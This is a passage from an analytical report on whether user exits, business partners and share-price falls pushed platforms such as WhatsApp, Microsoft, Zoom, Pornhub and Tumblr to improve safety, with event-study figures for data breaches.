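In early January 2021 WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, told users to accept new privacy terms by 8 February or lose access to their accounts. Many feared that Facebook would read their messages, but private chats remained encrypted so that only participants could read them. The new terms mainly concerned messages to businesses, and WhatsApp had been sharing some account data with Facebook since 2016.

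People responded by installing rival apps. The app analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Signal was downloaded about 246,000 times in the week before WhatsApp's announcement and 8.8 million times in the week after. Telegram reported 25 million new users in three days. These figures overstate how many people left WhatsApp, because people could install Signal and keep WhatsApp. WhatsApp had about 2 billion users in 2020 and more than 3 billion monthly users by 2025, so any loss was small or temporary.

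Still, the threat was credible, and WhatsApp reacted quickly. On 15 January it postponed the deadline to 15 May, blaming confusion about the terms. Turkey's competition authority had opened an investigation four days earlier, but India, WhatsApp's largest market, did not ask the company to withdraw the terms until after the postponement. The rush to rival apps is therefore the most likely cause of the delay.

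The terms took effect in May. At the end of that month, WhatsApp dropped its plan to gradually disable the accounts of people who refused them. By then regulators were involved too. Hamburg's data protection authority had barred Facebook from using WhatsApp data for its own purposes, and the Indian government had again demanded that WhatsApp withdraw the terms. India's competition authority fined Meta over the same terms in 2024, which suggests that WhatsApp had not abandoned them.

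### The slow exit from Twitter

Twitter had about 238 million daily users in mid-2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought it. It stopped publishing comparable figures under Musk, so much of the evidence about whether users left comes from the services that people joined.

Mastodon grew from about 300,000 monthly users in October 2022 to 2.5 million in November, then fell to about 1.4 million by the end of January. Many newcomers apparently couldn't find enough of the people they wanted to follow. Threads, which Meta launched in July 2023, reduced this problem by letting people sign up with their Instagram accounts and follow the same people they followed there. It gained 100 million accounts in five days, though many soon fell idle. By August 2025 it had reached 400 million monthly users, many of whom may never have used Twitter.

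Bluesky, a network that began as a project inside Twitter, grew in bursts. A court order caused one in August and September 2024, when Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X in that country. Another followed the US presidential election that November and brought Bluesky to 20 million accounts. In the European Union, where the law requires X to publish user numbers, X's monthly users fell from about 106 million in mid-2024 to about 95 million over the following winter. That is a substantial loss, but it came two years after the takeover, and most users stayed.

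X did not restore its old protections after users left. In December 2022 the company, then called Twitter, banned posts that promoted accounts on Mastodon and other rivals, which would have made it harder for people who left to tell their followers where to find them. It withdrew the ban within days after an outcry, including from Musk's own supporters. In November 2024, the month of the rush to Bluesky, X weakened its block feature so that users could still read the public posts of people who had blocked them.

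### Why WhatsApp gave ground

The five tests separate the cases as follows:

| Test | Uber, 2017 | Facebook, 2018 | WhatsApp, 2021 | Twitter/X, from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Clear, though sales recovered by March | None visible in North American daily use | Credible threat, little lasting loss | Partial and slow |
| Change | Emergency button, annual checks, tighter controls in London | New limits on outside apps | A postponement, then no penalty for refusing the terms | No old protection restored |
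| Cause | Mainly regulators and lawsuits | Mainly political and legal pressure | Users for the postponement; regulators also pressing by May | No change to explain |
| Duration | Lasted, with London's controls under licence | Required by order from 2019 | New terms took effect after three months | No change to assess |
| Harm | Fewer breaches in London; no US baseline from before the boycott | No good measure | No good measure | No evidence of a fall |

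Facebook owned WhatsApp, and Zuckerberg controlled both, so ownership cannot explain why WhatsApp's users got a concession that Facebook's did not. The reason was probably that WhatsApp was easier to leave. A group of friends can try Signal for one conversation without closing their WhatsApp accounts, whereas a Facebook user who moves elsewhere leaves behind years of photographs and contacts. WhatsApp's deadline also helped coordinate its users by making them consider leaving in the same few weeks. Postponing it was an easy way to stop that, and there was no comparable rush to leave when the terms took effect in May.

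## What happened when business customers, card networks or app stores threatened to leave?

A single card network or app store can seriously damage a large platform, whereas advertisers and users usually have to act together to influence it. Platforms have given in to card networks and app stores quickly. In December 2020 the pornography site Pornhub took down more than 10 million videos, four days after Visa and Mastercard stopped handling its payments. In 2018 the blogging platform Tumblr announced a ban on adult content 17 days after its app disappeared from Apple's App Store. Business customers are less concentrated, but they have also won changes. Microsoft in 2002 and the video-meeting company Zoom in 2020 both stopped work on new features to fix their security.

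Most of these changes lasted more than two years, but some improved safety more than others. Microsoft's and Zoom's customers wanted products that were safe to use. Apple and the card networks mainly wanted to keep illegal material away from their own businesses, and a platform could satisfy them by removing a lot of lawful material too.

A threat from one large business customer, card network or app store differs from a boycott because it doesn't depend on persuading thousands of others to join. It also gives the platform a single party to negotiate with, which can set a condition and decide whether the platform has met it.

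### Microsoft after Code Red and Nimda

Two worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, spread through Microsoft's software for running websites, Internet Information Server (IIS), in 2001. Code Red appeared in July and used a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier, but many companies had not installed the patch. Nimda appeared in September and also spread through email, file sharing and downloads from websites.

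Gartner, a research firm that advises large companies on buying technology, told clients infected by both worms to look immediately at alternatives to IIS such as Apache, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001). Patches arrived "almost weekly", and installing them made IIS expensive to run. In eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS*, Gartner's John Pescatore compared IIS to a Fiat, a car to buy only if you were prepared to have it fixed a lot.

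The threat was credible because Apache was free and already ran more websites than IIS. But ZDNet's *Microsoft IIS miscast as network villain* argued that switching would be extremely costly and do little about the underlying problems. Insurers could have raised the price of using IIS, but eWeek reported that none had said it would change its approach.

Microsoft first replied publicly that IIS was as secure as comparable products, according to LinuxSecurity. Its private response was more serious. *Get Secure, Stay Secure* (Cherry, 2001) reports that by early October the Windows division had reviewed its security tools and held conference calls with key customers around the world.

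On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, sent all employees a memo on what he called trustworthy computing. *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (Cherry, 2002) reported that security would now take precedence over features. Gates warned that people would otherwise be unwilling or unable to use the rest of Microsoft's work, according to the text that The Register published. The memo is strong evidence that the prospect of losing customers caused the change, because the head of the company gave that reason to his own staff, although he probably expected a memo sent so widely to reach the press.

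In February 2002, Microsoft's Windows division stopped writing new code for its next server software, and its programmers, testers and managers took security training, according to Directions on Microsoft (2002). They also searched the existing code for flaws. The halt took more than 8,500 engineers off their normal work for nearly two months and cost at least $100 million, according to *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln* (Abreu, 2002).

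A year after the memo, the security analyst Russ Cooper still thought Microsoft had to do more, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003). He was proved right in August 2003, when the Blaster worm exploited a flaw that was also present in Windows Server 2003, the product the engineers had just reviewed.

Microsoft then turned the one-off review into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL). Early versions took shape in late 2003, and senior managers made it mandatory in 2004, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2014). Under the SDL, a team must identify possible attacks on a product while designing it, test for those attacks, and pass a security review before release. Microsoft's *Trustworthy Computing at 10* explains that the purpose was to catch security problems early rather than add protection at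 the end.

Customers were not the only influence on Gates. Microsoft already had a Secure Windows Initiative, which trained programmers and improved tools and testing. *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (Howard, 2000) described it more than a year before the worms. In December 2001 Michael Howard, the engineer who wrote that description, explained security flaws to Gates in a two-hour meeting and gave him *Writing Secure Code*, a book he had co-written. Gates emailed the following Monday to say he had loved it, according to Howard's account in Microsoft (2022). Microsoft also wanted to repair its reputation before the upcoming launch of .NET, its new software for building internet services, according to *Gates* (Fisher, 2002).

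These influences explain why Microsoft had a remedy ready, but not fully why it idled 8,500 engineers in 2002 rather than in 2000. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* attributes the memo to Code Red, Nimda and an earlier attack. No American law required software to be secure, so the government is a less plausible cause than in most platform scandals. It remains uncertain how much of Microsoft's response was due to the customers who might leave and how much to embarrassment over the attacks.

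### What had lapsed by 2023

Microsoft has used the SDL for more than 20 years but has not kept security as high a priority as Gates made it. In 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyberattacks for the US government, concluded that Microsoft "has drifted away from this ethos" (quoted in CRN's *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach*).

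The board had investigated an attack in May and June 2023 in which hackers it linked to the Chinese government read email at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's. The hackers had obtained a signing key, which Microsoft's computers use to confirm that a user has logged in. Anyone with such a key can forge that confirmation without a password. Microsoft had created this key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but postponed doing so. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let the hackers use it to open business and government accounts too.

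The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) calls the attack preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the attack, using a log of who had opened which mailbox. Microsoft provided that log only to customers who paid for a premium licence, although its other customers also needed it to protect themselves.

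Market pressure on Microsoft had probably weakened since 2001. In 2001 a company could replace its Microsoft web server with Apache and keep the rest of its Microsoft software. By 2023 many organisations kept their email, documents and employee accounts in Microsoft's cloud, and the board wrote that such services had in some cases become as indispensable as electricity. Customers that dependent on Microsoft had little prospect of disciplining it by leaving.

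The board advised Microsoft to consider delaying new features until it had substantially improved security, much as Gates had done in 2002. Microsoft had already announced a new security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. Rob Joyce, a member of the board, wrote that he had seen "significant effort" to improve the foundations (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*).

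### Zoom's 90 days

Zoom grew from 10 million users in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020, as the pandemic sent offices and schools online. Strangers began to break into meetings and shout abuse or show pornography, which people called zoombombing. Zoom had also claimed since at least 2016 to offer end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people in a meeting decrypt what is said and shown there. In April 2020 it acknowledged that its service generally could not provide this, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2020).

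Customers could leave Zoom far more easily than they could leave Microsoft, because a meeting organiser only had to send a link to a different service. SpaceX was among several major companies that banned Zoom over security, according to UC Today's *Zoom’s Halfway to Realizing 90-Day Security Plan* (2020). In early April, New York City told its public schools to stop using it.

On 1 April Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, announced that for 90 days the company would build no new features except for privacy, safety and security, and would move all its engineers to that work. A week later Zoom set up a council of security chiefs from other companies and hired Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, as an adviser, according to Zoom (2020).

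Some of Zoom's most useful changes were to its default settings, because many new users never changed them. By mid-April, free accounts and single paid users had passwords and waiting rooms switched on, so a host had to admit each person, and school accounts required a password, according to a Zoom bulletin reproduced in *ZOOM 90-Day Security Plan Progress Report* (Calderon-Serrano, 2020). By the end of the 90 days, Zoom had released more than 100 features, including stronger encryption and a button for reporting abusive users, according to CRN India's *Zoom CEO Eric Yuan reinforced its commitment to privacy and security standards*. TechRadar's *Zoom confirms it missed this major security milestone* reports that the company missed its deadline for a transparency report on requests for users' data.

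Zoom planned to offer end-to-end encryption only to paying customers. It dropped that plan in June after privacy activists objected, according to Bradbury's *FTC finalizes settlement with Zoom*, and began offering the feature to everyone in October. Free users had no payments to withhold, so Zoom made this concession more because of complaints than because of lost business.

The bans did not shrink Zoom's business overall. By November its share price had risen more than 400% since the start of the year, according to Good Morning America. But when the bans began, most of its customers had joined only weeks earlier and had no reason to be loyal, so Zoom risked losing them even as it grew.

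The timing makes it hard to credit the freeze to customers alone. News of SpaceX's ban broke on the day Yuan announced the freeze. The New York schools' ban came afterwards, so it can only have influenced how Zoom carried out the plan. New York's attorney general had already written to Zoom on 30 March to ask about its security, and the press was reporting new flaws almost daily. Still, the attorney general had only asked questions, which Zoom could have answered without stopping all other development. Fear of losing its new business is therefore the best explanation for such a large response.

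The FTC announced a settlement in November 2020 that required Zoom to maintain a comprehensive security programme and banned it from misrepresenting its security. The commissioners approved it three to two. The dissenters, Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, objected that Zoom would pay no penalty and its users would get no redress, according to JD Supra. Once the order became final in early 2021, each violation could cost Zoom up to $43,280.

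Zoom made its first changes to the default settings seven months before the settlement, so the order did not cause them. But Zoom has been legally required to run a security programme since less than a year after the freeze, so nobody can tell how much of that programme it would have kept without the requirement.

### Pornhub loses the card networks

Until December 2020, anyone could upload a video to Pornhub without proving their identity, their age or the consent of the people shown. Some videos showed the sexual abuse of children, and others showed adults who had not agreed to be filmed or to have the video published. The victims were not the site's customers, and the site earned advertising money each time someone watched.

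The sequence of events in December is important for judging the cause:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 December | The *New York Times* publishes a column by Nicholas Kristof about abuse videos on Pornhub |
| 8 December | Pornhub bans uploads by unverified users and most downloads |
| 10 December | Visa and Mastercard stop payments to Pornhub |
| 14 December | Pornhub takes down all existing videos from unverified users |

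The number of videos on Pornhub fell from 13.5 million on the Sunday night to 2.9 million by Monday afternoon, according to BuzzFeed News. Earlier reports that day gave smaller reductions because the counter was still changing. The FTC's later figure of more than 10.5 million removed videos agrees with BuzzFeed's. DIGIT pointed out that Pornhub had suspended the videos pending verification and had not necessarily deleted them.

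Pornhub adopted its new rule on uploads on 8 December, before the card networks left, so the threat of their departure may have caused the change, but the departure itself cannot have. Mastercard said on 10 December that it had been investigating "over the past several days" and had confirmed unlawful content (Vega, 2020, *Mastercard, Visa, dump Pornhub following rape video exposé*). The mass removal of old videos is easier to attribute to the networks' departure, because Pornhub kept those videos when it changed its rules and took them down only after the payments had stopped.

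The site was also under pressure from a campaign called TraffickingHub, which had gathered two million signatures for closing it. Senator Ben Sasse was calling for a Justice Department investigation, according to Christianity Today. Card networks' rules also forbid unlawful sales, and a company that processes payments for such sales risks lawsuits from the victims. The networks acted without a government order, but criminal law helped make their threat credible.

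In September 2025, the FTC and Utah took action against Pornhub's owner, Aylo (formerly MindGeek). They alleged that Aylo began auditing its sites for abuse videos in 2020 only when card processors threatened fines or a loss of service and the media started reporting on the problem. The audits found tens of thousands of illegal videos and photos.

According to the complaint, Aylo often did just enough to end the threat. Its audits identified 35 channels that hosted and advertised illegal material. It banned only five and suspended others to avoid fines, then restored most of the channels "once the threat had passed" (complaint, quoted in Ferguson, Holyoak and Meador, 2025, *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*). The FTC also says that when a processor threatened a fine over one channel of violent videos, Aylo removed the channel from Pornhub and its paid version but left the same videos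 on its other sites.

The card networks could see a channel's name, but they could not easily see how Aylo handled videos that users flagged. Aylo promised to review these videos promptly. The complaint alleges that it instead waited until a video had at least 16 flags, and that more than 700,000 videos with fewer flags had piled up unreviewed. When Aylo later reviewed 70,000 of them, it found that 30% showed child sexual abuse. A moderator reviewed more than 2,000 videos and photos in an eight-hour shift.

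Even the December 2020 removal was incomplete. According to Ferguson and colleagues, Aylo later found thousands more illegal videos that had been on its sites for over a year, some with titles that made their content obvious. In October 2022 it began acting against people who had uploaded child abuse material, but they could return with a new username and email address. Aylo settled the case and admitted no wrongdoing, so no court has tested these allegations.

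The ban on unverified uploads has lasted. It was nearly five years old when the authorities acted in 2025, and 404 Media noted that Aylo already did much of what they demanded. But the pressure had continued during that time, with Visa and Mastercard also suspending payments for advertising on Aylo's sites in 2022. Since the settlement, a permanent order has required Aylo to review all content before publication and to confirm the age and consent of everyone shown. Older videos must come down until Aylo has made the same checks on them. Aylo also paid Utah $5 million.

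The card networks cost Pornhub much of its subscriber income, but the site kept its audience. In November 2024 it was still the seventh most visited website in the world, averaging 930 million visitors a month, according to Deseret News (2025). This may explain why Aylo accepted the new rules for so long. The free site could keep earning advertising money with a fraction of its old videos, so compliance was cheaper than it had looked.

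The amount of illegal material on Pornhub almost certainly fell, since most of the site's videos disappeared in a day. No good figures exist on how much of that material moved elsewhere. Even so, this is the strongest case so far of a platform's business partners protecting third parties, though the card networks needed a newspaper's reporting to see what they were helping to sell.

### Tumblr and the App Store

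Tumblr's app disappeared from Apple's App Store on 16 November 2018. Tumblr said only that it was working to resolve an issue with the app, until the technology site CNET discovered three days later that the app was removed because users had posted images of child sexual abuse. Tumblr compared every upload with an industry database of known images, but a routine audit had found some that were not yet in it, according to Silicon Republic's *Tumblr removed from App Store because of child abuse material* (2018).

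Tumblr removed those images at once. On 3 December it went much further and announced that it would ban adult content from 17 December (Stampler, 2018, *Tumblr to Ban 'Adult Content.' Some Users Aren't Happy*). Until then, owners of pornographic blogs had only had to mark them so that other users saw a warning. The app was back in the store by 13 December (The Next Web, 2018), four days before the ban took effect, so Apple evidently did not wait to see whether Tumblr could enforce it.

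The ban only loosely fit the problem, since it mostly removed lawful pictures of adults, and child abuse images were already illegal and against Tumblr's rules. A ban on everything sexual is easier to enforce because moderators don't have to estimate anyone's age. It may also have made the platform less attractive to people who traded in illegal images, but Tumblr published nothing that would show whether it did.

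Apple's influence is also hard to separate from other commercial and political motives. SBS's *Tumblr to ban all adult content* quotes Tumblr's chief executive, Jeff D'Onofrio, as saying that the company had spent "considerable time" weighing the pros and cons, which would fit a plan made before the crisis. Hill attributes the ban to Tumblr's wish to attract advertising. Indonesia had blocked the site earlier in 2018 over pornography, as Rappler reported, and South Korea's government had also clashed with it. The removal from the App Store probably determined the timing of the ban but may not have been the reason for it.

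The complete ban lasted almost four years, until Tumblr allowed nudity again in November 2022 while still forbidding explicit sex. Two months earlier, Matt Mullenweg, chief executive of Tumblr's new owner, Automattic, had explained why the site would not go back to its old rules. He cited the attitudes of card companies and app stores, and wrote that a permanent ban by Apple would probably force Tumblr to close. His explanation is unusually direct evidence that a supplier's threat can keep a rule in place long after the original scandal, even without further warnings.

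### Steam, itch.io and lawful games

When a state bans a publication, the publisher can usually see the rule and challenge it in court. But a payment company can end a contract without a hearing, and the people who lose their income may not be party to the contract. This objection is serious because the threats that led Pornhub to remove illegal videos also work against lawful material that someone powerful finds distasteful.

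The July 2025 dispute over adult video games illustrates the problem. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, had objected to *No Mercy*, a game with themes of rape and incest. The game was sold on Valve's Steam, the dominant store for computer games, and on itch.io, a much smaller store that lets anyone publish a game without prior approval. Itch.io banned it in April. On 11 July Collective Shout asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and three other payment companies to stop serving stores that hosted such games.

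Four days later, Steam changed its rules to require developers to comply with the standards of payment processors and financial institutions, according to 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*. On 23 July itch.io removed all adult games from its search and browse pages without warning their makers.

Collective Shout's evidence was weak. It told 404 Media that it had found almost 500 games on Steam tagged with rape or incest. But players assign these tags, sometimes as a joke, and the tags don't show whether a game glorifies abuse or is about surviving it. The group did not reply when asked whether anyone had played the games to check, according to 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago*. One developer told 404 Media that many transgender and queer people lived partly or wholly on their earnings from itch.io.

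In *Update on NSFW content* (2025), itch.io explains why it removed more than Steam did. Valve approves every product page on Steam, so it knew roughly what it was selling and could pick out particular games. itch.io had more than two million pages and could not trust their tags. It also had "limited ability to push back", because losing PayPal would have left it unable to pay many of its creators, including those who made no sexual content. GamingOnLinux's *itch.io to reindex free adult content* (2025) reports that itch.io restored free adult games to its listings within about ten days, but that paid ones would return much more slowly while it looked for other payment processors.

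Mastercard denied responsibility in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), stating that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allows all lawful purchases. Valve, which had asked to speak to Mastercard directly without success, disputed this within hours. The payment processors had rejected Valve's policy of selling whatever was legal, citing Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 and the risk to Mastercard's brand, according to GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025).

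Both accounts may be accurate. Mastercard deals with most shops indirectly. It sets rules for banks, the banks pass them on to processors such as Stripe, and the processors deal with the shops. Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 covers illegal transactions and those that could damage its brand. A processor risks a penalty if it allows a forbidden sale but loses a small fee if it refuses a lawful one. Each company in the chain therefore has a reason to be stricter than the one above it, and Mastercard can truthfully deny having asked for anything.

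Mastercard handled Pornhub better in this respect, because it investigated for several days and confirmed illegal content before it acted. In the 2025 video game case, by its own account, it had evaluated nothing. Pornhub's response still removed lawful material, since the site took down every unverified video. But nobody could establish that the people in those videos were consenting adults, and a mistake could do lasting harm to a real person. The same degree of caution is much harder to justify for video games, because their characters are fictional.

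The US government has since moved to restrict such refusals. An executive order of August 2025 is intended to stop financial institutions from denying service because of a customer's politics, religion or lawful industry, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). On 26 March 2026 the chairman of the FTC warned PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard by letter that refusing customers for their political or religious views could lead to an investigation. Payments Dive noted that the letters identified no specific violations, and adult games do not obviously fall under politics or religion. Neither measure protects a site that sells illegal material, so the networks could probably still act against such a site as they did against Pornhub in 2020.

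In November 2026, some makers of adult games still could not receive their foreign earnings through Japanese banks, and Japan's financial regulator did not recognise this as a problem, according to ずんこ。 (2026), *海外ゲーム収益が日本の銀行で受け取れない「いわゆるデバンキング問題」、金融庁では問題として認識されず*.

### What gave the threats their force

| Company | Who could leave | From threat to change | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Large customers, on Gartner's advice | About four months | The development process, but not the priority of security |
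| Zoom | Companies and schools | Days | A security programme, under federal order from 2021 |
| Pornhub | Visa and Mastercard | Four days | Verification of uploaders, under federal order from 2025 |
| Tumblr | Apple | 17 days | The ban on explicit sex, but not on nudity |

In all four cases, losing the counterparty would have hurt the company more than making the change. That was not true of Facebook in 2020, whose largest advertisers together supplied a small part of its revenue. Pressure from a few large counterparties therefore gets a faster response than pressure from many small ones, and is more likely to get some response.

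The kind of response differed with who made the threat. Microsoft's and Zoom's customers got repairs to the product, because they would have suffered from the next break-in and could check whether the product had improved, for instance by counting patches. Apple and the card networks bore little of the harm and could see little of how the platforms worked internally, so they got removals, which are quick and visible from outside. The alleged reopening of Aylo's channels is what one would expect when a supplier cannot see what happens after the threat has passed.

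The force of a threat to leave also depends on which side could more easily manage without the other, and that can change. Microsoft's customers became more dependent on it over two decades, and AI developers' business customers and suppliers could also become more dependent on the developers.

Concentrated suppliers, unlike advertisers and shareholders, can also change the behavior of a company whose owners answer to nobody else. Pornhub's parent was a private company in 2020, like X under Musk. But its owners could not have paid the card networks to take them back, and they changed the site within days.

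## Do falls in the share price make platforms safer?

There is little evidence that falls in the share price make platforms safer. On average, a company loses about 1% of its market value when news of a data breach comes out. Facebook lost far more after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of March 2018, but it regained the loss in less than eight weeks. Companies often oversee risk more closely after a breach, but this may be a response to the breach itself rather than to the fall in the share price. Investors can also react badly to safety measures. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, lost about a fifth of its market value in 2026 when it disclosed how much business it was losing because of its age checks.

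### What a fall measures

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits, so its price depends on what investors expect those profits to be. Karpoff argues that a fall after a scandal measures the losses investors expect and is not a penalty they impose. If they expect advertisers to leave and a regulator to fine the company, they will pay less for the shares before either happens. Adding the fall in the share price to the advertising revenue the company later loses would count the same loss twice.

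Selling shares takes no money out of the company, because another investor pays the seller. A lower share price does directly hurt a company that needs to issue new shares, since each one raises less money, but the most profitable platforms seldom need to do this.

Investors' expectations can also be wrong. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) advises researchers who use event studies to claim only to have measured the expected cost, not the actual one. Event studies of breaches also leave out breaches that companies never announced.

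### How a fall could reach managers

A fall in the share price could still change how managers behave. Many receive much of their pay in shares, so a fall makes them poorer. Technology companies pay engineers partly in shares too, so rivals' job offers look better after a fall. A low price also makes it cheaper for another company to buy the business and replace its managers.

Falls in the share price might also make platforms safer through lawsuits. American shareholders can sue a company that misled them, and they can claim more the further the price falls when the truth comes out. But the company or its insurer usually pays, not the executives. These suits also protect investors from deception more than users from harm. A company that had openly warned investors about a danger would have a good defence even if it had done nothing to reduce it.

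A controlling shareholder weakens all these routes. He can refuse a takeover, and he chooses the directors who set executives' pay and decide whether to settle a lawsuit. If engineers threaten to leave, he can have the company give them more shares, mostly at the other shareholders' expense. He does have more money at stake than anyone else. A founder who owns 15% of a $500 billion company loses $7.5 billion when the price falls by 10%. But nobody can overrule him if he decides to wait for the price to recover.

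### Facebook's fall, step by step

The Cambridge Analytica scandal shows how an event study works on a single platform:

1. Date the news. The reports appeared over the weekend after Friday 16 March 2018, so investors could first react on Monday 19 March.
2. Choose a window. Two trading days, 19 and 20 March, are long enough for investors to absorb the news.
3. Find the actual return. Facebook lost $50 billion in those two days, according to Business Insider. It had been worth $538 billion, as Wittenstein (2018), in *Cambridge Who?*, reports, so the return was −9.3%.
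4. Estimate the expected return from the way the share usually moves with the market. Suppose, for illustration, that the market fell 1.3% over the two days, that Facebook's β was 1.2 and that its α was zero. The expected return was then 1.2 × −1.3%, or about −1.6%.
5. Subtract. The abnormal return was −9.3% − (−1.6%) = −7.7%, a loss of a little over $41 billion.
6. Compare the result with ordinary noise. If the share normally strayed from its expected return by about 1% a day, it would stray by about 1.4% over two days. A fall of 7.7% is more than five times that, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

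The assumptions in step 4 make little difference here, since a β of 1 or 1.5 would change the abnormal return by less than half a percentage point. It is harder to tell what investors were reacting to. Legislators in the United States and Britain demanded answers within the same two days, so the fall includes some of the expected cost of new laws and fines. Within days the shares had fallen 20%, which Business Insider attributes partly to fears of European regulation.

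The recovery began in earnest in late April, when Facebook's first-quarter results showed that it was still gaining users. Revenue had risen 49%, according to Associated Press' *Facebook shares bounce back to pre-scandal level* (2018). Bloomberg's *Facebook Shares Recover From Cambridge Analytica Scandal* (2018) reports that the price passed its pre-scandal close of $185.09 on 10 May. That close was 55 days earlier. On 6 July the shares closed at a record $203.23, according to Shoot's *Facebook Stock Closes at $203, an All-Time Record High* (2018).

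The 55-day recovery shows that the pressure on managers was brief, since anyone paid in Facebook shares was better off by July than before the scandal. The scandal may still have hurt the share price in the long run, because the good results might have pushed it even higher otherwise.

Jeleskovic and Wan (2024), in *The impact of Facebook-Cambridge Analytica data scandal*, found that American technology firms had positive abnormal returns on average in the three days after news of the scandal. Investors apparently did not expect users or legislators to turn against the whole industry. After Mark Zuckerberg testified before Congress, however, the shares of some groups of similar companies fell significantly, though with a delay. This suggests that investors worried more about Congress's response than about users' response.

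Facebook restricted outside apps while its share price was down, so the fall may have added some urgency. But the price had recovered more than a year before the 2019 order that required Facebook to keep such controls.

### What a data breach costs

Data breaches, in which a company exposes people's personal information, provide far more cases than platform scandals do. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006), in *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?*, included breaches of every kind, from hacking to lost laptops. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, studied only attacks by outsiders that led to a loss of personal information. Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, used news headlines to find cyber incidents at North American companies, whether or not they exposed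 personal data. All three studies found average falls of less than 1%:

| Study | Events | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisti and colleagues | 79 breaches, 2000 to early 2006 | −0.41% on the day, −0.58% by the next day |
| Kamiya and colleagues, all attacks | 165 attacks, 2005–2017 | −0.84% over three days |
| Kamiya and colleagues, financial information lost | 118 of those attacks | −1.09% over three days |
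| Kamiya and colleagues, other information lost | 47 of those attacks | −0.23% over three days, not statistically significant |
| Celeny and colleagues | Incidents at 119 firms, 2012–2022 | −0.89% over three days |

*The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (2025) cites a similar average of −0.95% from a pooled analysis of 63 studies.

A 1% fall in the share price is a weak deterrent. The platform in the earlier example was worth $100 billion and could save $500 million by skipping a safeguard. If exposure cut its value by 1%, it would lose $1 billion. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss would be $100 million, a fifth of the saving.

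Some falls were larger than the average. In Acquisti and colleagues' data, retailers' shares lost 1.57% on the day, perhaps because shoppers can easily go to another store. Shares in companies that exposed the data of more than 500,000 people lost 2.66%, though there were only nine such cases. ChoicePoint, which collected and sold information about consumers, let criminals obtain more than 163,000 credit reports. Its shares fell 18% within weeks, from $46.01 to $37.64, but were back at their old price a year later.

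ChoicePoint's victims were mostly outsiders, and so were the victims in 17 of the breaches that Acquisti and colleagues studied. Shares fell by 0.60% after those 17 breaches, compared with 0.46% when the victims were customers, although Karpoff's finding about counterparties implies that breaches affecting outsiders should cost companies less. The samples are too small for the difference to mean much. One explanation may be that many of the companies whose breaches affected outsiders held the data for other businesses, which could take their contracts elsewhere.

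Investors expected attacks to cost companies much more than the immediate bills. For 21 attacks with known costs, Kamiya and colleagues compared the fall in market value with spending on investigations, repairs and legal penalties. These costs came to less than 7% of the combined $24 billion loss in value. But the comparison includes only attacks after which the share price fell, and some of those prices would have fallen by chance anyway. The gap therefore overstates investors' fears about damage to the companies' reputations.

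Newer studies reach different conclusions about whether breaches reliably lower share prices. A standard test treats each fall as separate evidence, but similar companies' shares tend to move together, and prices swing more widely when there is news. When Celeny and colleagues corrected for both problems, they could no longer distinguish the average fall across all incidents from zero. They still found an average loss of 1.3% after incidents that exposed data, and of 5.2% for companies in the health sector.

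Charoen and Khern-am-nuai (2024), in *Revisiting the (disappearing) cost of data breach disclosures*, studied breaches at S&P 500 companies from 2013 to 2021. They found much weaker share price reactions than earlier studies had. They attributed the change to consumers, who seem to have become used to breaches, and concluded that market forces may not be an adequate deterrent.

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, studied 776 incidents from 2012 to 2022. They estimated that companies lost an average of $309 million on the day of the news and twice that over three days. Losses were larger when influential outlets covered the attack and when it was the company's first.

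An average in dollars can mislead because a few very large companies can dominate it. Acquisti and colleagues found an average percentage fall that implied a loss of more than $140 million per breach. When they calculated the loss for each company, the average was only about $10 million, because the largest companies' share prices had barely fallen.

Smaller companies also had larger falls in the most recent data. Since 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, has required listed companies to report serious cyber incidents. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, collected 54 of these reports and measured the change in share price from the day before each report to five trading days after it. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell 7.5% on average, while shares in larger companies rose 0.4%. The dominant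 platforms are all worth more than $2 billion. The sample is small, however, and Block did not adjust for movements in the wider market.

Some of the damage may appear later. *The Sustained Negative Impacts of Cyber Incidents on Shareholder Value* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) covers incidents from 2022 to 2024 and reports that the affected companies were 4.9% behind after 250 trading days. But other events during the year could have affected their share prices, and companies that hackers breach may already have had other problems. Acquisti and colleagues, who followed prices for ten trading days, found that the loss was no longer statistically significant by the second day after the announcement.

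### What companies changed after a breach

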